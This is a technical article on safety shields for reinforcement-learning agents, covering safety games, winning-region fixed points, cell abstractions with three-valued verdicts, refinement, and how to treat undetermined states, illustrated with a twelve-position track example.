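# How a safety shield should act in states not yet proven safe or unsafe

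## Safety games, shields and abstract states

A safety shield stops an agent from taking actions that could lead to a violation of a safety rule. The agent is often a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward and will try some dangerous ones unless something prevents it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to such learners from earlier work on reactive systems. The designer computes the shield before the agent acts, using a precise statement of the rule and a simplified model of the environment. The model only has to cover what is relevant to safety. In the paper's example of a hot-water tank, the shield uses the water level and the state of the inflow valve, while the learner has to find out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level.

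The calculation does not always prove every state safe or unsafe. There are several defensible ways for a shield to act in the undecided states. The natural baseline for comparing them is the case where every state is decided, because the theory then fully determines which shield is right.

### The safety game

The calculation treats safety as a game between the agent and its environment. A safety game consists of a set of states, some of which the designer marks as unsafe; a set of actions for the agent; and, for each state and action, the set of states that may come next. In each round the agent picks an action and the environment then picks one of the possible next states. The agent loses as soon as play reaches an unsafe state, and wins if that never happens. (Alshiekh and colleagues have the environment move first and the agent reply. This only changes the bookkeeping, since a state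 must then also record the move that the agent is answering.)

Safety games treat the environment as a player in order to reason about the worst case. Most real environments are random rather than hostile, and they are usually modelled as Markov decision processes, which give the probability of each possible next state after an action. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) describes how to turn such a model into a game by keeping every transition with a probability above zero and ignoring the probabilities themselves. The shield must then guard against a one-in-a-million skid as if it were a likely outcome. The resulting guarantee is absolute if the model is correct, but the shield can block an action that is almost always harmless because of a very rare event.

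An agent has to plan ahead to stay out of unsafe states. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. Just short of the edge, the car hasn't fallen yet, but the driver can no longer stop it in time. So the calculation has to find the states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. These states form the *winning region*.

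One operator does the work. The *controllable predecessor* of a set Y, written CPre(Y), contains the states from which the agent can force the next state into Y. In other words, it contains each state that has at least one action all of whose possible next states lie in Y. Start with W₀, the set of all safe states, and in each round keep only the states that have a safe move within what remains:

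Wᵢ₊₁ = W₀ ∩ CPre(Wᵢ)

The loop repeats until a round removes no states. This must happen eventually if there are finitely many states, because the set never grows. The final set W satisfies W = W₀ ∩ CPre(W) and contains every other set that does, so it is the greatest fixed point. The empty set also satisfies the equation but is useless, so the loop starts with every safe state and removes states instead of starting with the empty set and adding them.

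W contains exactly the winning states. Every state in W is winning because it has an action that is certain to keep play in W, and the agent can go on choosing such actions forever. The loop also never discards a winning state. If a state drops out in the first round, the environment can reach an unsafe state in one step whatever the agent does. If it drops out in the second round, the environment can do so within two steps, and so on. *GenSys* (2021), which presents a tool for games with infinitely many states, proves both results for such games, though the loop may then run forever. For finite games the computation is modest, on the order of the number of states times the number of actions, according to Cano Córdoba's *Towards Responsible AI* (2025).

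### A running example with twelve positions

For example, an agent moves along a track with positions 0 to 11, of which 9, 10 and 11 are unsafe. It has two actions. "Forward" adds 3 to the position, capped at 11. "Back" subtracts 2, stopping at 0, except at position 8, where the agent slips to 9. The environment has no choices, so each action has exactly one outcome.

W₀ is 0 to 8. The first round removes position 8, because forward leads from it to 11 and back leads to 9, both outside W₀. Positions 0 to 7 stay, because back takes the agent from any of them to somewhere between 0 and 5, so W₁ is 0 to 7. In the second round, back still works from every remaining position, so the loop ends and the winning region is 0 to 7.

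| Position | Forward leads to | Back leads to | Actions that stay in 0–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | both |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | both |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | both |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | both |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | both |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | back |
| 6 | 9 | 4 | back |
| 7 | 10 | 5 | back |
| 8 | 11 | 9 | none |

Position 8 plays the part of the cliff edge. It breaks no rule, yet an agent standing there has already lost.

### The exact shield

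Once the winning region W is known, the shield allows in each winning state exactly those actions whose possible next states all lie in W. For the track, this allows 13 of the 16 state-action pairs available at winning positions: back at 0 to 7, and forward at 0 to 4. The shield blocks forward at 5, 6 and 7. Forward at 6 and 7 leads straight to the unsafe positions 9 and 10. Forward at 5 leads to 8, so a cruder filter that only checked whether the next position was unsafe would allow it, but would then have no action left to allow at 8.

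The water tank shows the same effect in a less artificial model. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The inflow can reach 2 litres a second, the outflow can fall to zero, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened, so opening it can add 6 litres before it can be closed. Alshiekh and colleagues solved the corresponding 602-state game, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve at any level above 93 litres.

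This shield is *sound*, meaning that no run it allows breaks the safety rule, given a correct model. A run that starts in W stays in W, and W contains no unsafe state. The agent always has a move, because every state in W has at least one action that passes the test. The shield also needs no record of the past. *Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2010) notes that in a safety game a strategy that depends only on the current state can be maximal, so in a finite game the shield can be a table with one row per state.

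The shield is also maximally permissive, where permissiveness is the share of truly safe actions that a shield allows. If it blocks an action in a winning state, at least one possible next state lies outside W, and from there the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does. Any other shield that allowed the action would therefore admit a run that breaks the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues argue this by constructing, for each blocked action, an environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far, and in which taking the action carries a non-zero probability of a later violation no matter how the learner behaves afterwards. The action may be safe in the real environment, but the shield relies only on the model, which does not rule out the constructed one.

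There is exactly one such shield, and Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling describe it as the union of all shields, meaning that it allows an action if any sound shield does. This works because when two actions both lead into W, the agent can pick either one each time and remain safe. Combining shields this way can fail for other kinds of rule. If the rule tolerates a small probability of violation, two policies may each be acceptable while allowing both would exceed the limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) finds that there are then generally many shields to which nothing more can safely be added, with no single best one. Cano Córdoba gives a simpler example, the rule that the agent must perform a certain action at least once. A shield has to step in at some point to enforce this rule, and whenever it does, it interferes with some agent that was about to comply one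 step later. For the plain safety rules considered here, the exact shield exists whenever the agent can win at all, and any sound substitute that takes less computation allows at most its 13 pairs on the track.

### Masking and replacement

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In *action masking*, the shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that passes this list to the learner as a row of true-or-false values at every training step. In *action replacement*, the agent proposes an action and the shield either passes it on or substitutes a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues call the first method preemptive shielding and the second post-posed shielding. At position 6 on the track, masking would offer the agent only back, while replacement would let the agent propose forward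 and then substitute back.

Masking and replacement use the same set of allowed actions and give the same guarantee, but their requirements differ. Masking requires checking every action in the current state, and an agent built to accept a restricted list. Replacement requires checking only the proposed action and having one safe action in reserve, and it works on a finished agent that has no information about the shield. The shield must then choose which safe action to substitute. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking and take the highest-ranked safe action. In one variant, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, choose the action that leads to states as many steps as possible from the nearest unsafe one. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found two common practices in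 the literature, drawing a safe action at random and calling a failsafe controller. They point out that only the controller is feasible when there is no time to compute the full set of safe actions.

Krasowski and colleagues also compared the approaches on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, along with a variant that moves the proposed action to the nearest safe one. All of them kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. This is weak evidence for a designer choosing between them for discrete actions, because the masking they devised for continuous actions only handles sets of safe actions shaped like boxes around a common centre, which they say can make it conservative.

 

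In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) found that controllers trained with a shield from the start performed better than those given one only after training.

### From states to cells

The loop that finds the winning region has to check every state, and the number of states grows quickly. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues modelled two cars approaching a crossing, with distances from 0 to 100 metres in steps of 2 and speeds from 0 to 20 metres per second in steps of 1. That gives 51 × 21 = 1,071 combinations for one car and about 1.15 million for two, and each further car would multiply the total by 1,071. If positions and speeds are continuous, there are infinitely many states, so the loop cannot check them one by one.

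The remedy is to group concrete states into *cells*, or abstract states, each of which the simplified model treats as a single state. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) lays a rectangular grid over the state space. In one of its examples, a player must keep a ball bouncing, and each cell covers a small range of heights and velocities. An action leads from cell C to cell C′ if it can take at least one state in C to at least one state in C′. A cell is initially marked safe only if every state in it is safe. The loop then runs as before, with cells in place of states. Each concrete state receives the actions that the shield allows in its cell.

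A shield computed in this way is also sound for the concrete system. Grouping states into cells only gives the environment more options, because it can in effect also choose where in the cell the agent is. An action that is safe in the cell game is therefore safe from every state in the cell. However, the proof assumes that the model contains every transition between cells. For complicated dynamics, the Uppaal Coshy tool finds transitions by simulating from sample points and can miss some, so the team checks the finished shield with statistical tests, which are weaker than a proof. Coarse models can also leave gaps in practice. In the pedestrian experiments of Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, runs occasionally reached states where the shield allowed no action, which they attribute to discretisation errors, but no run broke the safety rule.

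Cells rarely fit the boundary of a set exactly. *Interface Building for Software by Modular Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement* (2010) defines two ways to describe a set with them. The *under-approximation* of a set consists of the cells that lie entirely inside it. The *over-approximation* consists of the cells that share at least one state with it. When the two coincide, the cells are precise for that set.

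Suppose the track is divided into the cells 0–2, 3–5, 6–8 and 9–11. The last cell is exactly the unsafe set, but no combination of cells matches the winning region, 0 to 7. The under-approximation covers 0 to 5 and the over-approximation covers 0 to 8. They differ by the cell 6–8, which holds two winning positions and one losing one. A shield can guarantee safety for a whole cell only if the cell is in the under-approximation, and a proof that a cell is lost has to show that it lies outside the over-approximation. The exact winning region is known for the track, but in a system too large to solve exactly, the designer has only what the calculation on cells can prove. Some cells are then, in the terms of *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* (2016), neither winning nor losing but unknown.

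## How a state comes to have no verdict

Every state of a finite safety game is either winning or losing, and the loop on single states would eventually show which. A calculation on cells may not settle this, so it has three possible results for each cell. A cell is *proven winning* if the agent can provably stay safe forever from every state in it, whatever the environment does. It is *proven losing* if the agent provably cannot guarantee safety from any state in it. It is *undetermined* if the current division into cells proves neither. *Refinement* means splitting cells so that more receive a verdict.

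The theory dates from 2004, when de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan showed in *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games* that each state of an abstract game falls into exactly one of three classes. Either the agent has a strategy that wins however the missing details are filled in, or the environment has one, or the winner potentially depends on those details. *Temporal Logic Control for Stochastic Linear Systems using Abstraction Refinement* (2014) makes the same division for random systems, where winning means satisfying the rule with probability 1, and attributes its undecided regions to coarse abstraction. Other methods for random systems give bounds on each state's probability of staying safe.

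### Solving the game twice

The method solves the game on cells twice, and both passes apply the operator CPre to a set Y of cells. The result is a set of concrete states whose boundary may run through the middle of a cell, and the two passes treat such a cell differently. The cautious pass rounds down, keeping a cell only if all of it lies in CPre(Y). The generous pass rounds up, keeping a cell if at least one of its states lies there. Write under(X) and over(X) for the under- and over-approximation of a set X, and W₀ for the set of safe states, as before. The two loops are then

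Yᵢ₊₁ = under(W₀) ∩ under(CPre(Yᵢ))

Zᵢ₊₁ = over(W₀) ∩ over(CPre(Zᵢ))

starting from Y₀ = under(W₀) and Z₀ = over(W₀). Each loop drops cells until a round changes nothing, so each ends in a greatest fixed point. The cells in the final Y are proven winning and the cells outside the final Z are proven losing. Cells that are in Z but not in Y are undetermined.

The cautious result is correct, as in the exact game, because every state in Y has an action that is certain to keep play in Y. The generous pass keeps every cell that contains even one winning state, so any cell it drops contains only losing states.

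The true winning region thus lies between the two results. Walker and Ryzhyk, in *Predicate Abstraction for Reactive Synthesis*, state this for games in which the agent tries to reach a target. Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues (2014), in *AbsSynthe*, prove it for safety games, working from the opposite side. Their loops start with the unsafe cells and keep adding cells from which the environment can force play into the set. Each pass is an ordinary game with two outcomes, so no special solver is needed. Grumberg, Lange and colleagues do the same in model checking, the automatic verification of a finished system, by replacing one three-valued game with two ordinary ones.

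On the track with cells 0–2, 3–5, 6–8 and 9–11, both loops start with the first three cells. As in the exact calculation, position 8 is the only one without an action that stays within 0 to 8. The cautious loop therefore drops 6–8 in its first round, while the generous loop keeps it. In the second round the cautious loop has only 0 to 5 left, but going back still keeps the agent inside that range, so nothing more changes.

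| Cell | Positions with an action that stays in 0–8 | Cautious pass | Generous pass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | all | keeps it | keeps it | proven winning |
| 3–5 | all | keeps it | keeps it | proven winning |
| 6–8 | 6 and 7 | drops it | keeps it | undetermined |
| 9–11 | irrelevant, already unsafe | never includes it | never includes it | proven losing |

Cell 3–5 passes the cautious test only because the loop treats all the surviving cells as one set. Going back takes the agent from 3 or 4 into cell 0–2, but from 5 it stays in cell 3–5. The only cell it can reach from all three positions is 6–8, by going forward, and that cell is undetermined. Earlier three-valued frameworks recorded a guaranteed move only if it had one target cell, so they would have left 3–5 without a verdict.

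If a guaranteed move could have only one target cell, refinement could even destroy a proof. If 0–5 were one cell, going back would lead from every position in it to the same cell, and 0–5 would count as winning. Splitting it into 0–2 and 3–5 would lose the verdict on 3–5. De Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan avoid this by allowing a guaranteed move to have a set of cells as its target. They prove that refinement can then make an unknown verdict definite but can never change a definite one.

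The cautious loop above requires every state in a cell to have some action that leads into Y, but the action may differ from state to state. If half the states in a cell need a left turn and the other half a right turn, the cell is proven winning, but a shield with one list of allowed actions per cell has no action it can allow there. In the abstract game of Brenguier and colleagues, the agent has to answer each move of the environment with an action that works from every state in the cell. This requirement may prove fewer cells winning, but each winning cell comes with an action that the shield can allow.

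### Splitting a cell on the losing border

Splitting cells at random could waste a lot of computation. In 2007 de Alfaro and Roy published an algorithm that chooses which cell to split, and Neis (2008), in *Solving Games Via Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*, writes out its version for safety games. The algorithm picks an undetermined cell on the border with the losing ones, meaning a cell with at least one state from which the environment can force the next state into a proven losing cell. It then separates exactly those states from the rest. If L is the set of proven losing cells, the chosen cell v becomes

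v₁ = v ∩ EPre(L) and v₂ = v \ v₁

where EPre(L) contains the states in which every action has at least one possible next state in L. All states in v₁ are lost, and the next generous pass drops the new cell. The remainder, v₂, may receive a verdict at the same time, or it may stay undetermined until a later split.

If no cell mixes safe and unsafe states, there is always a cell to choose. Suppose that no undetermined cell contained a state from which the environment could force play into L. The agent could then keep play inside the final Z from every state in Z. Every cell in Z would therefore pass the cautious test, so none would be undetermined.

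The only undetermined cell on the track is 6–8. From position 8, both actions lead into 9–11, while from 6 and 7, going back leads to 4 and 5. The algorithm therefore splits the cell into 6–7 and 8. When it solves the game again, both passes keep 6–7 and drop 8, which proves that 6–7 is winning and 8 is losing. All five cells now have a verdict, and the winning ones cover positions 0 to 7, exactly the winning region.

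Cell 6–8 was undetermined because it contained both winning and losing states. A cell can also be undetermined because of a bad grouping elsewhere. Suppose positions 3 and 8 shared one cell and every other position had its own. The pair would be undetermined, since 3 is winning and 8 is losing. Positions 5 and 7 are both winning, but they would be undetermined too, because 5's two actions lead to 8 and to 3, and 7's only safe action leads to 5. Neither 5 nor 7 borders on the losing cells in the sense required by the rule for choosing a cell, so the algorithm splits the pair first, and that one split settles all the positions.

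Even when every cell has a verdict, the shield may not be exact. Forward is safe at positions 3 and 4, but at 5 it leads to 8. A shield that allows the same actions in every state of a cell must therefore block forward at all of 3–5, so it allows only 11 of the 13 pairs in the exact shield. Splitting 3–5 into 3–4 and 5 would recover the other two, but the algorithm splits cells only to classify them, and 3–5 already has a verdict.

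### Stopping once the start is decided

Undetermined cells are left over mainly because most of this software solves a narrower problem than a shield designer's. It was built for synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a specification, where the first question is whether the agent can win from the initial state. If it can, one winning strategy is enough, and a controller that follows it never visits most of the other states.

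*The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* describes a configuration of the Simple BDD Solver that sorts states into winning, losing and unknown, using a refinement loop inspired by de Alfaro and Roy. It stops as soon as all the initial states are found to be winning or one is found to be losing. The paper explains that the other states then need no classification. This is right for the competition, because the solver only has to report whether a controller exists.

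The solver also starts from a very coarse abstraction. It tracks only the variables that the safety rule directly depends on and lets the others take any value in each round, so states that agree on the tracked variables share a cell. For the water tank, the solver would track the water level but not the valve, because the rule against overflowing depends directly only on the level. At 98 litres, the tank is in no danger if the valve is closed, but if the valve has just opened, the tank can overflow before the valve is allowed to close again. These two states would share a cell, which would stay undetermined until the solver added the valve to its abstraction. If the initial state receives its verdict first, the solver never adds the valve.

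Suppose the agent on the track starts at position 0. The first cautious pass proves cell 0–2 winning, so a solver with this stopping test ends before splitting any cells. An agent that always goes back stays at 0 forever, which is enough to prove the start winning. But a learner tries different actions to see what rewards they bring. Two forward moves take it from 0 to 3 and then to 6, which is in the cell the solver left undetermined. When the learner is at 3, the shield must allow or block the forward move without a verdict on where that move leads.

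Some optimisations that make synthesis fast also leave more states without a verdict. The algorithm of Brenguier and colleagues also returns as soon as it has decided the initial state, and it restricts the search to states that play could reach from there if the environment followed a winning strategy. They show that it can safely ignore all other states. But if the agent can win from the start, the environment has no winning strategy, so the set of states the algorithm needs to examine is empty. In practice it uses an over-approximation of that set and shrinks it as it runs, so a more effective optimisation leaves a shield with fewer verdicts when the game is winnable.

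A designer who uses such a tool should therefore replace its stopping test. It would be enough to split cells until no action can lead directly into an undetermined cell from a proven winning cell that the agent can reach. Settling every undetermined cell is more than a shield needs, because a cell that the agent can never enter doesn't require a verdict. Newly proven cells may have undetermined neighbours, so the designer has to repeat the check after each split. Some methods leave the remaining splits until the system is running.

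### When the calculation cannot finish

Even with a better stopping test, refinement may run out of time or memory. The circuit games of Brenguier and colleagues have a state for every combination of values the circuit's memory elements can hold, so forty elements give about a trillion states.

The SYNTCOMP 2015 results give some idea of how often this matters. The organisers ran the tools on 250 problems, with 32 gigabytes of memory and an hour of processor time per problem. No sequential tool solved more than 195, and 30 problems were not solved by any of them. Eleven remained unsolved when parallel versions were included. These figures aren't a general failure rate, because the organisers deliberately chose about a fifth of the problems from those that no tool had solved before. However, the tools only had to decide the initial states, and classifying all the states a shield may need can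 take considerably longer.

In the same results, the solver with the refinement loop solved 195 problems, the most of any configuration and 10 more than the same solver without the loop. But a year earlier, Brenguier and colleagues had found that a fixed-point computation without abstraction was the best version of their algorithm on the vast majority of benchmarks, though a few examples could be solved only with abstraction. They suspect that their low-level circuit descriptions gave the abstraction too little structure to exploit. A designer therefore has good reason to try the exact calculation first, because if it finishes, no states are left undetermined.

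Approximating the calculation can also leave a cell undetermined. Walker and Ryzhyk, who used refinement to construct device drivers automatically, found exact CPre too computationally demanding on real systems, so they approximated it. The cautious pass then rounds down further than the cells require, and the generous pass rounds up further. They group the concrete actions into abstract ones and start the generous version by assuming that every abstract action is available everywhere, and the cautious version by assuming that none is. Their algorithm corrects these assumptions as needed before it splits any cells, because correcting them takes much less computation. A more precise CPre may therefore settle an undetermined cell without a split.

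In games with infinitely many states, refinement may go on forever. For example, suppose a counter can hold any whole number and falls by one each round, and the rule is that it must never reach zero. The agent has no choice, and every starting value eventually loses. Refinement begins with two cells, zero and everything above zero. The second cell is undetermined because the counter reaches zero in one round from 1 but not from higher values. The algorithm splits off 1 as losing, then 2, then 3, and always leaves an undetermined cell with infinitely many values. No finite set of cells can avoid this, since at least one must contain infinitely many numbers.

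*Localized Attractor Computations for Infinite-State Games* (2024) notes that solving games with unbounded data is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can solve all of them. Its example is a robot that must collect a required number of samples before it may leave a mine. A loop that works backwards from the exit first finds that the robot can leave if it has enough samples, then if it is one short, then two short, and so on without end. A person sees immediately that the robot can always leave, because its count rises every round and must eventually reach the required number. The paper automates arguments of this kind and applies them to small parts of the game. On its own benchmarks, the method finished within minutes, while existing tools failed on almost all of them. A designer whose refinement keeps producing similar splits may therefore do better to look for such an argument than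 to add computing time.

Neis notes, however, that refinement must end if the game has a finite region algebra, a finite collection of regions that is closed under set operations and under the controllable predecessors of both players. Games with real-time clocks have one. De Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan prove that whenever a safety property holds at a state of an infinite game, some finite abstraction proves it. Their proof groups states that satisfy the same parts of the property, so a shield would have to separate the winning states from the losing ones in advance. The theorem therefore guarantees that suitable cells exist but gives no practical way to find them. It also covers only safety properties, whereas a losing verdict means that the environment can force a violation, which is a different type of property. The counter shows that such a verdict may have no finite proof covering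 all the states it applies to.

Physical systems with continuous states usually fall between these cases. If the designer uses a rectangular grid and the winning region has a curved edge, some cells will straddle the edge at any resolution. Smaller cells only make this undetermined band thinner, and they require much more computation. For two cars, each with a position and a speed, halving the cell width in all four dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 16.

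### Unfinished refinement and unfinished iteration

If the computation stops early, the shield's soundness can depend on which loop was interrupted. Refinement is an outer loop that splits cells, and each pass runs two inner loops that compute Y and Z. Stopping between splits does not affect soundness, but stopping the inner loop for Y before it finishes can produce a shield that leads the agent into a violation.

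If the last cautious pass has finished, its result is a fixed point, and a shield built on it is sound however coarse the cells are. On the track before the split, Y covers positions 0 to 5. It leaves out the winning positions 6 and 7, but an agent that stays inside it is safe forever. Further splits could enlarge the proven winning set but would not change any verdict already reached.

A greatest fixed point computation stopped midway gives no such assurance, because the current set can still contain losing states until the loop has finished removing them. On the track, the cautious loop starts with cells 0–2, 3–5 and 6–8 and removes 6–8 in its first round. If the computation stops before that round is complete and someone uses the current set as the winning region, the shield will treat all positions from 0 to 8 as winning. It will allow an agent at 2 to move forward to 5 and then to 8,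 where no action can save it.

The loop removes the track's bad cell in one round, but other games need many rounds. If the loop runs on the individual values of the counter and stops after a hundred rounds, it has removed the values from 1 to 100 and kept everything above, even though all the remaining values are losing. Unfinished refinement of the same game would produce a cell with the same values but correctly label it undetermined.

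Real solvers work in the same direction. The SYNTCOMP report describes Demiurge, a tool whose learning-based method starts with the set of all safe states. It repeatedly looks for a state from which the environment can force play out of the current set, generalises it to a larger group of states that must also be removed, and removes them all. This is efficient and the final set is correct, but a copy saved halfway through would still include every losing state the tool had not yet found.

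An interrupted loop still gives some usable information. The generous loop removes a cell only if the environment can force a violation from every state in it within a known number of rounds, so the cells it has already removed are proven losing. The cells the cautious loop has removed are merely not proven winning. A cell that survives i rounds of the cautious loop is safe for at least i more steps if the agent plays correctly. But a shield can't simply keep the agent inside the surviving set, because the move that guarantees this safety may lead to a cell that survived only i − 1 rounds.

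In a safety game, the loop grows the set of losing states, and the complement of that set is too large to be the winning set until the loop ends. Anyone used to games with a target can easily get this wrong, because in those games the loop grows the winning set. It starts with the target and adds states from which the agent can force its way there, as in the version that Walker and Ryzhyk describe. Every intermediate set therefore contains only winning states, though it may not contain all of them.

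One more round of the cautious loop is enough to check a set of uncertain origin. If the round removes no cells, every state in the set is winning, provided the model is correct. On the track, the extra round removes nothing from the set of positions 0 to 5, but it removes cell 6–8 from the set of positions 0 to 8.

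## Blocking undetermined states as if they were unsafe

The simplest rule for undetermined cells is to keep the agent out of them. The shield allows an action only if every possible next state lies in a proven winning cell, so it blocks undetermined cells as well as losing ones. A designer who uses this blocking rule can skip the generous pass and run only the cautious one. The papers on grid-based shields discussed below all use this rule without presenting it as a choice. Their software marks a cell safe if it can prove the cell safe, and unsafe otherwise.

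### Why the rule is sound

Let Y be the set of all states in proven winning cells. The proof for the exact shield works for Y because Y is also a fixed point. It contains no unsafe state, and every state in it has at least one action whose possible next states all lie in Y.

The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead back into Y. By induction, a run that starts in Y never leaves it, and the agent always has a move.

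A shield that blocks every action never permits a violation, so a proof of safety is not enough without a proof that the agent can always move. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) includes this requirement in its definition of a winning strategy, which must permit at least one action after every history it allows.

The blocking rule is the most permissive shield that confines the agent to Y, since every action it blocks could take the agent outside Y. To allow more actions, a shield needs information beyond the verdicts about the undetermined states.

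The proof assumes that the run starts in Y and that the model is correct. If the start state is undetermined, the induction has no base case. If a disturbance missing from the model pushes the system out of Y, the proof no longer applies from that point, though the test may still allow an action that leads back to Y. On the track with cells 0–2, 3–5, 6–8 and 9–11, Y covers positions 0 to 5, and an agent pushed to 6 can go back to 4. At 8 the test blocks both actions, so something else, such as a fallback controller, has to choose.

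A similar problem arises when the system can leave the grid. In the bouncing-ball example of Brorholt and colleagues, the grid for Uppaal Coshy covers velocities up to 13 metres per second in either direction, but the ball can go faster. The tool can stop with an error, count everything outside the grid as safe, count it all as unsafe, or sample some outside states and count the whole exterior as unsafe if any sample is. With the last setting, the samples include a contradictory state in which the ball is in its "stopped" mode while moving at 26 metres per second, 22 metres up. That makes the exterior unsafe, and the shield then forbids hitting a ball that is already too fast. Counting the exterior as safe gives a more permissive shield, but its soundness then depends on the unchecked assumption that the states outside the grid are safe.

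### What the rule costs on the track

The blocking rule allows both actions at positions 0, 1 and 2, but only back at 3, 4 and 5. These are 9 of the 13 pairs in the exact shield. Two of the missing pairs are forward from 3 and forward from 4, which the shield blocks because they lead into the undetermined cell 6–8. The other two are back from 6 and back from 7. The shield does not block these moves, but an agent that starts in Y can never make them because it cannot reach 6 or 7. If the reward is at position 7, the agent can never collect it, even though going there and returning would be safe every time.

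The loss depends on where the cell borders fall as well as on the number of cells. Three cells of width four (0–3, 4–7 and 8–11) do better than the four cells of width three. Going back from any position in 4–7 leads to a position from 2 to 5, so the cautious pass proves all of 0 to 7 winning. If a designer switched from width four to the finer width three, positions 6 and 7 would no longer be proven winning.

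Splitting existing cells cannot cause this kind of damage, because states already proven safe or unsafe stay that way. If a grid needs finer resolution, halving the cell width is therefore safer than choosing a new width that doesn't divide the old one evenly.

### One list of actions per cell, or a check on each state

A designer can implement the rule in two ways. The shield can store a list of allowed actions for each cell, containing only those that lead into Y from every state in the cell, and look it up at runtime. Alternatively, the shield can compute where each action could lead from the exact current state and allow the action only if all those next states are in Y. The soundness proof above applies to the second version. In the first, the agent can be left with no allowed action.

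Suppose the designer groups the track's positions badly, into the cells {0}, {1, 8}, {2}, {3, 4, 5}, {6, 7} and {9, 10, 11}. The cautious pass drops {1, 8} because 8 is lost, then stops. Cell {3, 4, 5} is proven winning because each of its positions has a safe move. But the only safe move from 3 is forward, since going back leads to 1, and the only safe move from 5 is back, since going forward leads to 8. No action is safe for the whole cell, so the table lists none for it. The table still allows an agent at 2 to go forward to 5, because 5 is in a proven winning cell, and the agent then has no allowed action.

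The remedy is to make the verdicts and the runtime check match. If the shield uses a table, the cautious loop should require a single action that works from every state in a cell, as Brenguier and colleagues do. On this grouping, the stricter loop first drops {3, 4, 5}. It then drops {6, 7}, because the only safe move from there leads to {3, 4, 5}, and ends with only positions 0 and 2.

| How the loop proves a cell | Runtime check | Pairs allowed | Proven positions without a move |
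|---|---|---|---|
| Action may differ between states | exact state | 10 | none |
| Action may differ between states | one list per cell | 6 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| One action for the whole cell | one list per cell | 2 | none |

The grid-based tools use the stricter loop, so their tables have no empty rows for safe cells. Solvers built for synthesis may not use it. In the solver with the refinement loop from *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)*, the agent can force a move from an abstract state if this is possible for any values of the hidden variables. That wording lets the action depend on the hidden values, which is impossible in a table with one row per cell. A designer who builds a table from such a solver's verdicts should check for cells that are proven winning but have no allowed action. If there are any, running the stricter loop from the existing verdicts removes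 them and any cells that depended on them.

The exact-state check is at least as permissive as a table built on the same verdicts, and often more so. After the track's cell 6–8 is split, the exact-state check allows all 13 safe pairs, while the table allows 11.

This extra freedom requires a precise measurement and a model that can run on the device. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) points out that the exact state is usually unknown and only a rounded value is available. If a sensor on the track reads 4 but may be off by one, the check must cover 3, 4 and 5, and it blocks forward just as the table does. The paper also criticises controllers that must contain the whole abstraction, which may have millions of states and billions of transitions. The exact-state check avoids this by computing next states from the concrete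 model, but it needs that model at runtime.

The same work identifies the relation between system and abstraction that makes the table sufficient, and proves that this relation is both necessary and sufficient when the controller receives only the current cell. *Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control* (2025) restates the condition. Every action available in an abstract state must also be available in every concrete state that the abstract state represents, and the abstract transitions must cover every state the action can lead to from those concrete states. An ordinary grid with a complete transition relation satisfies this condition.

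The bouncing ball has two actions and, in Uppaal Coshy, 1.43 million cells. A plain table needs two bits per cell, or about 360 kilobytes. The exact-state check needs only one bit per cell, to record whether it is proven winning, but it also has to compute the possible next states at every step. Brorholt and colleagues used JuliaReach, a tool that computes a set guaranteed to contain every possible next state, on 3.6 million cells, and the whole synthesis took 41 hours. With two actions per cell, that is roughly 20 milliseconds per calculation on a desktop processor. The player acts every 100 milliseconds, so two calculations would fit. They might not fit on a small embedded processor or for a system with many actions, whereas a table lookup takes almost no time in either case.

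### Grid-based shields in practice

The bouncing ball example shows how finely the state space may have to be divided under the blocking rule. The player can hit the ball only when it is at least four metres up. Brorholt and colleagues compared simulation from sample points, as in Uppaal Coshy, with JuliaReach for finding the transitions between cells.

Sampling can miss a transition, so it may classify an unsafe cell as safe. With 900,000 cells and two sample points per dimension, the resulting shield let through an unsafe run. With four points per dimension, the team found no unsafe runs in a million episodes, even though the agent chose its actions at random. JuliaReach can include transitions that never happen, so it may fail to prove that some winning cells are safe, but its shield is safe by construction. On the grid of 3.6 million cells, sampling with four points per dimension took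 19 minutes, while JuliaReach took 41 hours. The two shields largely agreed, with the JuliaReach one slightly more cautious, so for this model the proof mainly required more computing time.

Besides using smaller cells, a designer can recover blocked states by changing the coordinates. In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) chose coordinates in which the cell borders follow the system's natural motion. Their introductory example is a point that circles the origin, with a round obstacle in the middle. The system has only one action, and every starting point outside the obstacle is safe forever. On a grid of 16 square cells, however, the cautious loop proves no cell safe. Some state in each cell leads to a cell already marked unsafe, so the marking spreads until it covers the whole grid. In polar coordinates, the point's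 distance from the origin never changes, so a cell outside the obstacle leads only to cells at the same distance. The loop then removes only the cells that touch the obstacle.

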